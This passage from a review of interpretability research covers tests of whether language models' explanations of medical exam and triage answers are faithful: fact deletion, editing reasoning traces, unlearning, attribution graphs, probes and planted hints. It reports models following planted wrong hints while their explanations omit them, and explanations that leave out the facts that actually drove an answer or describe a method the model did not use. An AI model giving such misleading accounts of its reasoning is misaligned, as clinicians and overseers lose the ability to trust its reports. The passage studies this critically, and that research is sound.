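### Results on medical exam questions

Matton and colleagues applied the method to 30 patient cases from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing exam questions. They removed facts but did not replace them, because the clinical meaning of a small change in a test result is hard to judge. Each model answered every version 50 times, which came to 17,200 answers per model.

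| Model | Faithfulness score | 90% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.77 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 0.34 | 0.05 to 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 0.30 | 0.01 to 0.59 |

The explanations carry some information about what drove the answers, but the intervals overlap so much that the ranking could easily be due to chance. The edited cases also add some error. When the team checked 50 by hand, 10% had a fault, such as a fact deleted from one sentence but left in another.

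All three models are now old, but newer models have been scored on a different task, a set of questions designed to provoke social stereotypes. On these questions, Matton and colleagues found scores of 0.56 to 0.75 for the three older models, and Luo and colleagues found 0.62 to 0.78 for three newer open models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. The two teams measured influence differently, so comparing their scores gives weak evidence about progress.

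### The patient with an eating disorder

One of the 30 cases describes a 19-year-old woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice. She is anorexic, insists that she is "a fatty", and refuses fluids and hospital meals. The question asks for the best long-term management, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually chose cognitive behavioural therapy. The results for each fact are below.

| Fact | Effect of removing it (CE) | Share of explanations crediting it (EE) |
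|---|---|---|
| Alert and oriented on arrival | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Refuses further treatment | 0.10 | 0.96 |
| Age | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Low blood pressure and pulse | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| Believes she is overweight | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| Collapsed at practice | 0.05 | 0.84 |
| Received a litre of fluid | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Anorexic | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Gender | 0.03 | 0.00 |

The most influential fact is that she was alert and oriented, but none of the 50 explanations cited it as a reason. Without that fact, Claude's most frequent choice became inpatient psychiatric therapy. Relying on it may be medically sound, since an alert patient is less likely to need a psychiatric ward. But a doctor who read the explanations would conclude that her blood pressure mattered and her mental state did not, and would not know that the advice might change for a drowsy patient.

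The score for this case is −0.27, with an interval from −0.75 to 0.22. The score depends almost entirely on the first row. The plain correlation between the two columns is about −0.33, but removing that row changes it to about +0.21. For a single case, the table is much more informative than the score.

In the anorexia row, removing the diagnosis barely changed the answers, even though the question is about treating anorexia. Matton and colleagues suspect that the model could still infer the diagnosis from the patient's refusal of meals and her belief that she is overweight. If so, the explanations correctly cited the diagnosis as an influence on the answers, and the test underestimated its effect.

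A correlation also ignores how large the effects are. In this case, the facts' effects on GPT-4o's answers all lay between 0.01 and 0.04, so its score of 0.13 depends on differences that could be noise. An omission is clearest when the omitted fact had a large effect. In another case, a confused man with a body temperature of 32°C had spent the night in a cold flat with the windows open, and the question was which of his drugs was responsible. Removing the cold flat had an effect of 1.32 on Claude's answers, more than three times that of any other fact, but 84% of Claude's explanations did not credit the flat.

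### Removing only the facts that the model cites

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, used a simpler method. They gave six models 150 MedQA questions and asked each for its reasoning, its key clinical concepts and an answer. They then removed the cited concepts one at a time and asked again. They counted a concept as causal if removing it changed the answer.

Only 23.3% of the cited concepts passed the test for being causal. The share was lower when the model's original answer was correct (21.2%) than when it was incorrect (39.8%). It also tended to be lower on questions where the model's answers were more consistent across repeated runs (rank correlation −0.466). Bolla and colleagues conclude that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and then rationalise them with plausible medical explanations. They warn against treating accuracy or consistency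 as a sign of sound reasoning.

The test appears to use only one query after each removal, so some answers will have changed by chance. The consistency figures show how large this problem could be. The first column of numbers in the table shows how often a model departed from its usual answer when the prompt was unchanged.

| Model | Different answer, same prompt | Different answer after a removal |
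|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 4% | 23% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B distilled version) | 8% | 33% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 9% | 13% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 17% | 28% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 27% | 28% |

If the removal runs used the same temperature as the repeated runs, removing a concept changed OpenBioLLM's answers little more than repeating the same question did. This random variation also contributes to the negative correlation with consistency, because a model whose answers vary between runs will seem to depend on whatever the tester removes.

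The paper's worked example raises another doubt. For a newborn with a heart defect, the concepts GPT-4o-mini cites include DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism. Both count as causal, but neither appears in the case as printed. The model inferred them, so a tester cannot delete them from the question.

Bolla and colleagues also compared the models with each other and found that pairs gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts. They take this as a sign that agreement can hide different reasoning. However, when a single model answered the same question repeatedly, its lists of concepts overlapped by only 3% to 14%, so two models overlapped about as much as one model did with itself. Much of the difference may come from labelling, such as "cardiac anomalies" in one list and "congenital heart defect" in another.

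Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, ran a deletion test on stronger models. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered 100 MedQA questions in at most five reasoning steps, and had to support every step with an exact quotation from the case. The team then replaced one quotation at a time with "REDACTED", which changed the answer for 10% of GPT-5's steps, 12% of Claude's and 11% of Gemini's.

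The method avoids the DiGeorge problem, because every deleted phrase is in the question. But the question often repeats the deleted fact elsewhere. In the paper's own example, a baby boy has "recurrent bacterial infections", and the next sentence mentions that he has been in hospital several times "due to his bacterial infections", so blacking out the first phrase removes almost no information. Afolabi and colleagues rightly call their figures a lower bound on the influence of the steps.

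### Four findings and a threshold

Even a perfect deletion can miss a fact that the model used. Suppose a model adds one point for each of four findings and diagnoses a disease if the total is above 2.5. A patient has all four findings, so the total is 4. The model's rationale, "I made this diagnosis because of these four findings", is completely faithful. But deleting any one finding leaves a total of 3, so the diagnosis doesn't change.

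Removing any one finding lowers the total to 3, which is still above 2.5, so the diagnosis stays the same. The deletion test therefore classifies none of the four cited findings as causal and gives a faithful rationale a score of 0%.

A second patient has only three of the findings, for a total of 3. Removing any one of them lowers the total to 2 and changes the diagnosis, so the score is 100%. The model used the same rule for both patients, and its explanations were equally faithful. The scores differ only because the second patient was a borderline case.

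When the evidence for an answer is far above the threshold, deleting any single fact cannot bring it below, so confident answers must score low on a test of single deletions, however faithful the rationale. Correct answers will tend to score low too, because models are usually right where the evidence is plentiful, and exam questions often supply several findings that point to the same diagnosis. Bolla and colleagues found a gap between correct and incorrect answers, and also found that models depended more on individual concepts in hard questions than in easy ones. One would expect both results even if every rationale in their study were faithful.

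It also accounts for a strange result from Afolabi and colleagues. When GPT-5's original answer was correct, 5% of deletions made it wrong, but when the original was wrong, 31% of deletions made it right. The paper treats this as likely evidence of unfaithfulness, though not proof. But wrong answers are often borderline, and almost any change can flip them. The 31% also comes from only about eight questions, the ones GPT-5 originally got wrong.

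None of this shows that the rationales were faithful. A model that recognised the question from its training data and invented its reasons would also keep its answer after every deletion, so the test cannot distinguish it from a faithful one. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) notes the same limit in an earlier family of deletion tests, which could not tell an unfaithful explanation from redundant information. The low percentages are therefore poor evidence that the reasons in medical rationales mostly don't affect the answer. An omission like the one in the eating-disorder case is much stronger evidence, because redundancy cannot make a fact seem to influence the answer when it doesn't.

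### Shifts in probability and larger deletions

One remedy is to measure how the probability of an answer changes and not only whether the most likely answer changes. Siegel and colleagues give the reason in two numbers. A test that only looks for a different top answer counts a shift from 49% to 51% as important and ignores a shift from 1% to 49%. They use the total variation distance instead:

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ_y | P(y) − Q(y) |

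We can apply this to the counting model by assuming its probability of making the diagnosis rises smoothly with its point total s: p = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(s − 2.5))).

| Findings present | Probability of the diagnosis | After removing one | After removing two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 27% | 5% |
| 4 | 95% | 73% | 27% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 99.3% | 95% |

For the patient with four findings, deleting any one of them now lowers the answer's probability by 22 percentage points. For a patient with six, the drop is less than one point, and 50 runs would usually all give the same answer both before and after the deletion. Estimating probabilities from repeated runs therefore helps with fairly confident answers but not with near-certain ones. If a provider reveals the probabilities themselves, a tester can compare the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which fall by exactly 2 for every finding removed in all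 three rows.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) found that a version of Siegel and colleagues' test that only checks whether the answer changed predicts most of the variation in results from the version that uses probabilities. The simpler version may be good enough for ranking models over thousands of ordinary questions, but it would not help in the case of the patient with four findings, where no single deletion changes the top answer.

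The other remedy is to remove several facts together. With four findings, removing any of the six possible pairs changes the diagnosis, but with six findings, removing two is not enough. The number of combinations also grows quickly as facts are added. The eating-disorder case has nine facts and 36 pairs, so testing every pair 50 times would take 1,800 answers from each model for that one question.

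Choosing the groups by their meaning would take less work. In the eating-disorder case, a tester could remove the diagnosis, the refusal of meals and the belief that she is overweight together, since the model could infer the others from any one left in. Matton and colleagues propose this kind of joint removal as future work. Another option is to delete all the cited facts at once and compare the result with deleting the same number of uncited ones, because any case stops making sense if enough of it is missing. If deleting the cited facts has no more effect than deleting the uncited ones, that is evidence against the rationale. If it has much more effect, the cited facts matter as a group, though perhaps not every one of them does.

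Replacing a fact can also work better than deleting it, because a model given "normal weight" has less reason to infer anorexia from the rest of the case. But the edited case may not make medical sense. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that applying Matton and colleagues' method to breast cancer records produced medically inconsistent patients.

### Predicting the answer to a changed case

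Mayne and colleagues reason that if an explanation reveals how a model decides, reading it should help someone predict what the model will do with a slightly different patient. An explanation can pass this test even when the facts are redundant. If the counting model wrote that any three of the four findings were enough, a reader could correctly predict that removing one finding would leave the diagnosis unchanged and that removing two would change it.

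The reader first sees a case, the model's answer to it and a changed case, and predicts the model's answer to the changed case. The reader then predicts again with the explanation available. Mayne and colleagues score the improvement as a share of what was possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. A negative value means the explanations misled the reader.

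They tested 18 models from 2025, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. The topics included heart disease, diabetes, the recurrence of breast cancer, and whether an employee would quit. For the changed cases, they used other records from the same datasets that differed from the originals in at most two features. This avoids impossible patients, but it sometimes changes two facts at once. Five smaller language models served as the reader.

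Every model's explanations helped predict its answers. Across models, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%, or about 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. By topic, it was highest for diabetes (43%) and lowest for moral dilemmas (6%). Some of the shortfall from 100% is unavoidable, since nobody can perfectly predict a model that answers partly at random. For Qwen3-32B, which scored 36%, even a reader who knew its most likely answer to every case would have reached only 78%.

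Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five readers made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the team swapped the genders. In the breast cancer records, misleading explanations were most common when the change involved radiation therapy. They were not unusually common when it involved the degree of malignancy, which influenced the answers most.

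A reader might also predict better simply because the explanation contains useful medical information. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) warns that it is hard to ensure that people predict from the explanation and not from their own knowledge of the world. Asking for a prediction before and after the explanation controls for knowledge the reader already had, but not for knowledge the explanation supplies.

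Mayne and colleagues checked for this by swapping in explanations from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations produced a larger gain in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which they see as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But for GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with another family's. Nearly nine tenths of the benefit came from text by a model that had no access to how the first one decided, so the 35.9% gain is not a measure of self-knowledge. The two models may use similar criteria, in which case the other model's explanation could be accurate for both.

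The gain also depends heavily on the task. Luo and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same models with the stereotype questions. Qwen3.5-9B had a correlation of 0.78 between influence and mention, but its explanations achieved only 0.6% of the possible gain in prediction. The correlation may overstate how faithful the explanations are, because a model can raise it just by leaving out details that obviously don't matter, such as where a scene takes place. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examined mistakes and unusual behaviour on open-ended prompts, and found that ordinary explanations from two Qwen models didn't help any of five readers, the strongest of which was Claude Opus 4.8.

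The advice patients ask for is usually given in prose, which is harder to predict than a yes or no. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, tested GPT-4 Turbo on questions that patients had sent to a Taiwanese health website. From each explanation they extracted the patient details it relied on and the actions it recommended. They then counted how many of those actions reappeared in the model's advice on new questions that contained all the same details. The share was 51% when the model explained before answering and 59% when it explained afterwards. In a comparable test on news summaries, the shares were 81% and 89%.

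A patient who read the model's explanation that a long-running blocked nose and frequent sneezing called for a particular test could not rely on the model to recommend that test to someone else with the same symptoms. The exact figures are uncertain because GPT-4 Turbo also split the explanations into parts, and did so correctly only 57% of the time for the medical questions. Some changes in advice may also have been right, if the new question included a detail that called for different care.

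## Altering the model's reasoning and examining its internal activity

Changing a fact in the case shows whether that fact affected the answer, but not whether the written reasoning did. To test the reasoning, a tester can leave the case alone and edit the trace, for instance by changing the chest-pressure trace to say that rest has helped. The tester then puts the edited trace back as though the model had written it and asks for the recommendation. If the model still recommends an ambulance, it may have corrected the mistake using the man's message, which is unchanged.

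### Cutting, corrupting and replacing the reasoning

Most of these tests originated in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Later researchers added the forgetting test in the last row.

| Test | What the model receives | What the tester compares | If the answer changes | If it stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting short | The question and the first few sentences of its reasoning | Answers with partial and full reasoning | The missing sentences mattered | The model had already settled on the answer, or could finish without writing more |
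| Inserting an error | The reasoning up to one sentence, now wrong; the model writes the rest | Answers before and after the error | The model uses what it has written | It ignored the error, corrected it or didn't need that sentence |
| Filler | Dots in place of the reasoning | Answers with dots and with real reasoning | The content of the reasoning mattered | The model could answer without it |
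| Forgetting | The question alone, after training has made one sentence of the reasoning less likely | Answers before and after the training | The model probably relied on the knowledge in that sentence | The training failed, the model had another route, or the sentence was irrelevant |

Lanham and colleagues tested a chat model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. One algebra problem asked what percentage of a population owns at least four televisions if 30% own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two percentages and got 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%, so its answer depended on the arithmetic it had written.

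Reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Without reasoning, the model could answer 82% to 96% of the science questions, compared with 28% of the algebra problems. On seven of the eight question sets, a smaller model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the large one. A model seems to depend on written reasoning mainly when it cannot answer without it. If so, a capable medical model will often keep its answer on easy cases, however a tester alters its written reasoning.

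Lanham and colleagues also tested whether something other than the content of the reasoning improved accuracy. Replacing the reasoning with dots gave no improvement over omitting it, so the extra computation that comes with a longer text was not the cause. Rewording the reasoning hardly changed accuracy, so the model was unlikely to be encoding useful information in its choice of words.

An unchanged answer is weak evidence of unfaithfulness, for much the same reason as in the deletion tests. A model that recognises a heart attack immediately can still correctly describe what it recognised, and Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning written after the conclusion is fixed may be faithful. Models also correct themselves without saying so. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model calculates the long side of a triangle as 16 but later uses the correct value, 13. A patient is better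 off if the model disregards a mistake in its written reasoning, but anyone reading that reasoning would be following steps that do not lead to the answer.

### Training the model to forget one step

Deleting a sentence from the trace does not delete the knowledge behind it. A model that no longer sees "a heart attack can cause pressure that rest does not relieve" still knows this. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore changed the model itself:

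1. The model writes its reasoning and answers the question.
2. The team trains a copy of the model to make one sentence of that reasoning less likely. The training adjusts only layers that earlier research had linked to stored facts, and targets only content words, so that the copy does not forget how to write reasoning in general.
3. The copy answers the question directly, without writing any reasoning.
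4. The team repeats this with a fresh copy for every sentence. If forgetting any one of them changes the answer, the reasoning counts as faithful.

The training has to remove the sentence without otherwise damaging the model. On average, it lowered the probability of the target sentence by 19% to 72%, depending on the model and the questions. The trained copies gave the same answers as before to about 95% or more of a set of other questions, and their scores on a general exam barely changed.

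Across four small models and four sets of questions, between 22% and 71% of the reasoning passed the forgetting test. That test gave a higher figure than inserting errors in 12 of the 16 combinations. For Llama 3 8B on harder school science questions, the figures were 40% for forgetting and 16% for inserting errors. Tutek and colleagues regard their result as a lower bound, since a model may have several routes to an answer and forgetting one leaves the others.

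The test may also be too easy to pass. A single influential sentence is enough, even if every other sentence is invented. That sentence may only state the answer, in which case training against it could change the answer for a trivial reason. The results also do not cover the hard questions where writing out the reasoning changes the answer, because the team could only use questions that the model answered the same way with and without reasoning.

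Readers were poor at identifying which reasoning steps affected the model's answer. Tutek and colleagues asked them to rate how strongly each step supported the answer, and the ratings had a correlation of only 0.15 with the effect of making the model unlearn that step.

The tests can also disagree about the same reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran the filler and forgetting tests on reasoning from three small models. Gemma 3 4B tended to score higher on the filler test and lower on the forgetting test, while the two Llama models showed the opposite pattern. These results are compatible because the filler test measures whether the model uses the text in front of it, while the forgetting test measures whether it uses the same knowledge when it writes nothing. A score such as "60% faithful" therefore means little unless the report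 names the test.

### How much of an effect passes through the reasoning

Causal mediation analysis divides the effect of something in the prompt into two parts. The indirect effect passes through the written reasoning, and the direct effect bypasses it. Zaman and Srivastava define them as averages over many cases:

Direct effect = E[ p(x′, c) − p(x, c) ]

Indirect effect = E[ p(x, c′) − p(x, c) ]

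Here x is the original message, and c is the reasoning the model wrote for it. The message with something added is x′, and the reasoning the model wrote for that version is c′. The probability of a particular answer is p. To measure the two effects, the tester has to pair each message with the reasoning written for the other.

Suppose the man with chest pressure adds that his wife thinks he should call an ambulance. These invented figures give the probability that the model recommends one:

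| | Reasoning written without the remark | Reasoning written with the remark |
|---|---|---|
| **Message without the remark** | 60% | 85% |
| **Message with the remark** | 70% | 92% |

The direct effect is 10 percentage points (70 − 60), the indirect effect is 25 (85 − 60), and the total effect is 32 (92 − 60). The direct and indirect effects sum to more than the total because the remark adds less when the reasoning already favours an ambulance.

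A large indirect effect shows that the reasoning helped to produce the answer, but not that the cause appears in it. After the wife's remark, the model might write more about the danger signs and never mention her. Zaman and Srivastava found indirect effects from suggestions that the reasoning left out. A doctor reading such a trace would see steps that contributed to the advice, but would not learn what had influenced those steps.

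### Editing the reasoning of medical image models

Bhowal, Gir Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, applied the error test to medicine. They tested two open models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma-4B, on 1,000 questions each about X-rays and other scans. The main results cover the roughly 500 questions per model that had a fixed set of answers, nearly all yes or no. They used GPT-4o-mini to change one clinical detail in the model's own reasoning, such as the side of the body or the size of a mass, so that the edited text would lead a reader to a different answer.

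A model might follow the edited text only because it tends to defer to any text it receives. Bhowal and colleagues therefore presented the same edit in two ways. In one, they labelled it "Evidence" in the prompt and told the model to rely on nothing else. In the other, they put the edit where the model's own reasoning would be, so the model only had to write the answer. They also reran the "Evidence" version without the instruction to trust it, and with a plain grey image in place of the scan.

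| What the model received | LLaVA-Med answers that changed | MedGemma answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded reasoning as evidence, same facts | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| Edited reasoning as evidence, told to trust it | 36.3% | 55.9% |
| The same, without being told to trust it | 38.0% | 46.9% |
| The same, told to trust it, with a grey image | 38.7% | 68.3% |
| Edited reasoning in place of the model's own | 76.2% | 61.6% |

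Deference to the instruction explains about a sixth of MedGemma's changes in the evidence version and none of LLaVA-Med's. The position of the text mattered far more for LLaVA-Med, whose answers appear to depend little on its reasoning in one version and mostly follow it in the other. Labeling the text "Your own earlier finding" did not have the same effect as changing its position, and only 18.4% of LLaVA-Med's answers changed with that label.

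The high figures in the last row are less impressive than they look. LLaVA-Med's reasoning averaged 11 words, and a sentence like "the cardiac silhouette appears to be enlarged" practically answers whether the heart is enlarged. Edits that added or removed a finding worked best in that version, producing the intended answer 86% of the time for LLaVA-Med and 74% for MedGemma. For all other edits, the rates were about 55% and 52%. Swapping left and right worked only 17% and 47% of the time, but these rates are based on just 29 and 38 questions.

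Following the reasoning closely can lower accuracy. When MedGemma received the edited text as evidence, its accuracy on yes/no questions fell from 72% to 48%, even though it still had the scan, which contradicted the text.

### Features and attribution graphs

In all the tests so far, researchers infer what happens inside a model from its answers. Researchers with access to the model can also examine its activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each token. A feature is a pattern in those numbers that often corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. An attribution graph is a diagram of how features the prompt activates strengthen or weaken other features and finally the output.

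In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) drew such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then for Austin. To test whether the answer depended on the Texas step, the team replaced the Texas features with California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

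Their medical example concerns a pregnant woman with pain in her upper right abdomen, high blood pressure and mildly abnormal liver tests. When asked for one further symptom to check, the model chose visual disturbances. The prompt does not name pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features for it were active and promoted that answer. When the team suppressed those features, the model suggested a different symptom. Suppressing features can therefore test the influence of a diagnosis the model inferred, which deletion tests cannot remove because the case never mentions it.

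The graphs can also show that an explanation is false. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. Barez and colleagues classify this kind of failure as incomplete, not false. That seems generous, because the model described a different method from the one in the graph. They are right that only internal access could reveal the failure, since the answer and the explanation are both correct arithmetic.

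Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were successes. At that rate, an auditor could not count on the method to explain a particular triage reply that went wrong. The graphs also describe a simplified substitute for the model and leave some of the model's activity unexplained, so each finding needs to be checked on the real model, as in the Texas swap.

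### Inside the multiple-choice effect

Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that some models gave safer advice in prose than when they had to choose a lettered answer. An overlapping team later looked for the cause inside three small open models in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* They gave the models the same 60 vignettes in patients' wording, with and without multiple-choice instructions at the end.

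In each model, the three selected features that respond to medical text were active on the case description in both formats, but completely inactive when the model was about to choose its answer letter. The similarity on the case description is partly automatic, because the instructions come after the case and a model cannot use later tokens.

Medical features show only that a text is about medicine, so the team also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the model's activity whether a case was an emergency. The table gives its accuracy on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

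| Model | On the case description | Just before the letter | Just before the prose reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.95–0.96 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

The team concludes that the format effect probably arises near the choice of answer, not while the model reads the case. The probe provides stronger evidence against the reading stage than for the answer stage. Information about urgency also became harder to detect before prose replies, so this cannot explain why the formats differ. Qwen3-8B also chose an acceptable letter in 75% of cases even though the probe did no better than chance just before the model answered, so the information must have reached the answer in a form the probe missed.

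Attempts to change the answers by altering the model's internal activity mostly failed. When the team suppressed or adjusted features associated with the format in Gemma 3 4B, at most 2 of its 60 letter answers changed. The team learned more from a test that needs no internal access. When they shuffled which letter stood for which advice, the model's average accuracy rose from 55% to 70%, close to the 72% it achieved in prose. With the original letters, it had often chosen B, a doctor's visit within weeks, for patients who needed one within two days. Shuffling had little effect on the two larger models, which already did better with letters than with prose.

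### Translating internal activity into text

Features and graphs take expertise to read. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says such tools "don't speak for themselves" and describes an alternative that produces ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe a set of activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have captured much of the information in the activations.

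The triage team tried this tool on Gemma 3 12B. In all 60 cases, the text it produced for the case description was mainly about the patient. The text for the point just before the answer letter was mainly about the multiple-choice format in all 60 cases, but it still mentioned medical content. Some clinical information was evidently still present at that point, contrary to what the inactive features had suggested.

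A description can contain a false detail even when the reconstruction is close, because the second model can ignore that detail and still rebuild most of the activity. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, warns that the descriptions can contain false claims and vary with the model layer the tester examines. It recommends independently confirming even recurring themes. In 2026, then, a description that mentioned a patient's insurance status would have been a good reason to change that status in the case and run the model again, but not proof that the status had influenced the advice.

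### Access to weights and traces

Forgetting tests, attribution graphs and probes require the model's weights, the numbers that define it. Editing the reasoning requires the full trace and a way to insert the altered version as the model's own reasoning. A hospital that buys access to a commercial model usually has neither, because providers keep the weights private and often withhold the raw trace. The hospital could paste edited reasons into a new prompt as evidence, but for LLaVA-Med that method changed fewer than half as many answers as editing the reasoning in place.

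The hospital could ask the provider to run the tests, or choose an open model and run them itself. Testing an open model as a stand-in for the commercial one would be risky, because even closely related models behave differently. Switching from letters to prose raised accuracy by 17 percentage points in Gemma 3 4B and lowered it by 10 in Gemma 3 12B.

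## Planting a suggestion and checking whether the explanation admits it

A hospital that can't see a model's weights or trace can still test its rationale by adding a cue (a suggestion that favours a particular answer) to the prompt. If the answer follows the cue, the hospital checks for a disclosure, meaning a mention of the cue in the rationale.

The test has four steps:

1. Ask the question without a cue and record the answer.
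2. Ask it again with a cue that favours a different answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer moved to the one the cue favours.
4. Count how many of the rationales in those cases mention the cue.

Suppose the model advises the man with chest pressure to call an ambulance. The tester then adds a line from a referring doctor, "Impression: muscle strain from lifting", and the model now advises him to see his own doctor this week. If the rationale mentions the referring doctor's opinion, a reader knows to ask how thorough the examination was. If it mentions only the shopping and the stairs, the reader will assume the model reached the same view independently.

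Medical records also contain cues that nobody planted. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) describes diagnostic errors that staff copy from one progress note to the next until they read as confirmed history. The dismissive relatives in the ChatGPT Health study were also a cue, and they shifted some of the borderline advice.

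A model is not necessarily wrong to follow a cue, since the referring doctor, unlike the model, has seen the patient. The test measures only whether the model discloses in its rationale that the doctor's opinion influenced its answer.

Step 3 has to check for changes to the cued answer specifically, because answers also change by chance. Linzmayer and Elhadad took questions that a small reasoning model had answered correctly and asked them again without a cue. Of the new answers, 20.5% were wrong, but only 5.2% were the wrong option that the cues favoured. With a cue, the model chose that option 69% or 86% of the time, depending on the kind of cue.

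Step 3 also removes cases in which the cue had no effect on the answer, since the rationale need not mention it then. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, skipped this step. In December 2025, Mehta gave 11 models general-knowledge questions with hints towards wrong answers. Under ordinary instructions, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of replies, and GPT-5.2 did so in 2%. But in one of the paper's examples, a model correctly answers what GDP stands for despite a tag marking a wrong answer as verified, and is still counted as failing to report the hint. The published totals imply that only 382 of the about 3,000 replies that did not mention the hint gave the hinted answer.

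### Early results

Turpin and colleagues made the test well known in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team arranged multiple-choice options so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The explanations gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

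In 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the test on models that write a reasoning trace, this time stating an answer in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the cue about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Chua and Evans, also in 2025, found disclosure rates of 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which was not trained to reason at length. Reasoning models seem to disclose more, but the 20-point difference between the two DeepSeek-R1 results shows that the rate also depends on the cues and the scoring.

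Barez and colleagues describe a case in which researchers could also look inside the model. Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that passed through the value 0.8 and ended at 4. The attribution graph showed that the model had worked backwards, choosing 0.8 because it would lead to 4.

### Hints on medical exam questions

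Afolabi and colleagues ran the test on the same 100 MedQA questions as their deletion test. They added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" and compared each answer with the model's answer without a hint. Correct hints brought accuracy to 99% or 100%. The table gives the results for wrong hints.

| Model | Chose the hinted answer | Moved to it from another answer | Drop in accuracy | Explanations that mention the hint |
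|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74% | 72% | 65 points | Almost none |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80% | 77% | 69 points | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 82% | 74 points | Almost none |

Claude's 51% covers all the questions with a wrong hint, including about 23 where its answer did not change. An explanation that mentioned the hint only to reject it would count. If all 23 of those explanations mentioned the hint, then so did about 36% of the explanations where the hint changed the answer. If none of the 23 did, the figure is about 66%. The team searched for typical phrases, so it may have missed subtle mentions, but that is unlikely to explain the near-zero rates for the other two models.

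Disclosing the hint did not stop Claude from following it about as often as the others did. Disclosure would only have let a reader discount the answer.

The size of the effect depends partly on the wording. A line that begins "Hint:" in an exam question looks as if the examiner wrote it, so a cooperative test-taker would trust it. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that models trained to follow instructions can be expected to comply with explicit hints. A referring doctor's tentative opinion might have less influence.

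They also tried a version of the letter pattern from 2023. Each prompt gave three worked examples whose correct answer was always B, then a question with a different correct answer. The models chose B only 1% or 2% of the time, and accuracy was slightly higher than without the pattern. Newer models may be less sensitive to position, or these questions may be too easy for a weak cue to matter. No explanation mentioned the pattern, but because the pattern didn't influence the answers, this test can't show whether the models would disclose such an influence.

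### Seven kinds of cue

*MedOmni-45°* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares different cues using a benchmark of 1,804 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 500 come from MedMCQA, an existing exam collection. A language model drafted the rest from Chinese textbooks and licensing exams, and medical annotators checked them. Every question appears once without a cue and 14 times with one, because each of the seven kinds of cue comes in two versions that favour different wrong options. The cues include a supposed clinical guideline, a user's opinion, a highlighted option, and a claim that the model itself gave that answer earlier.

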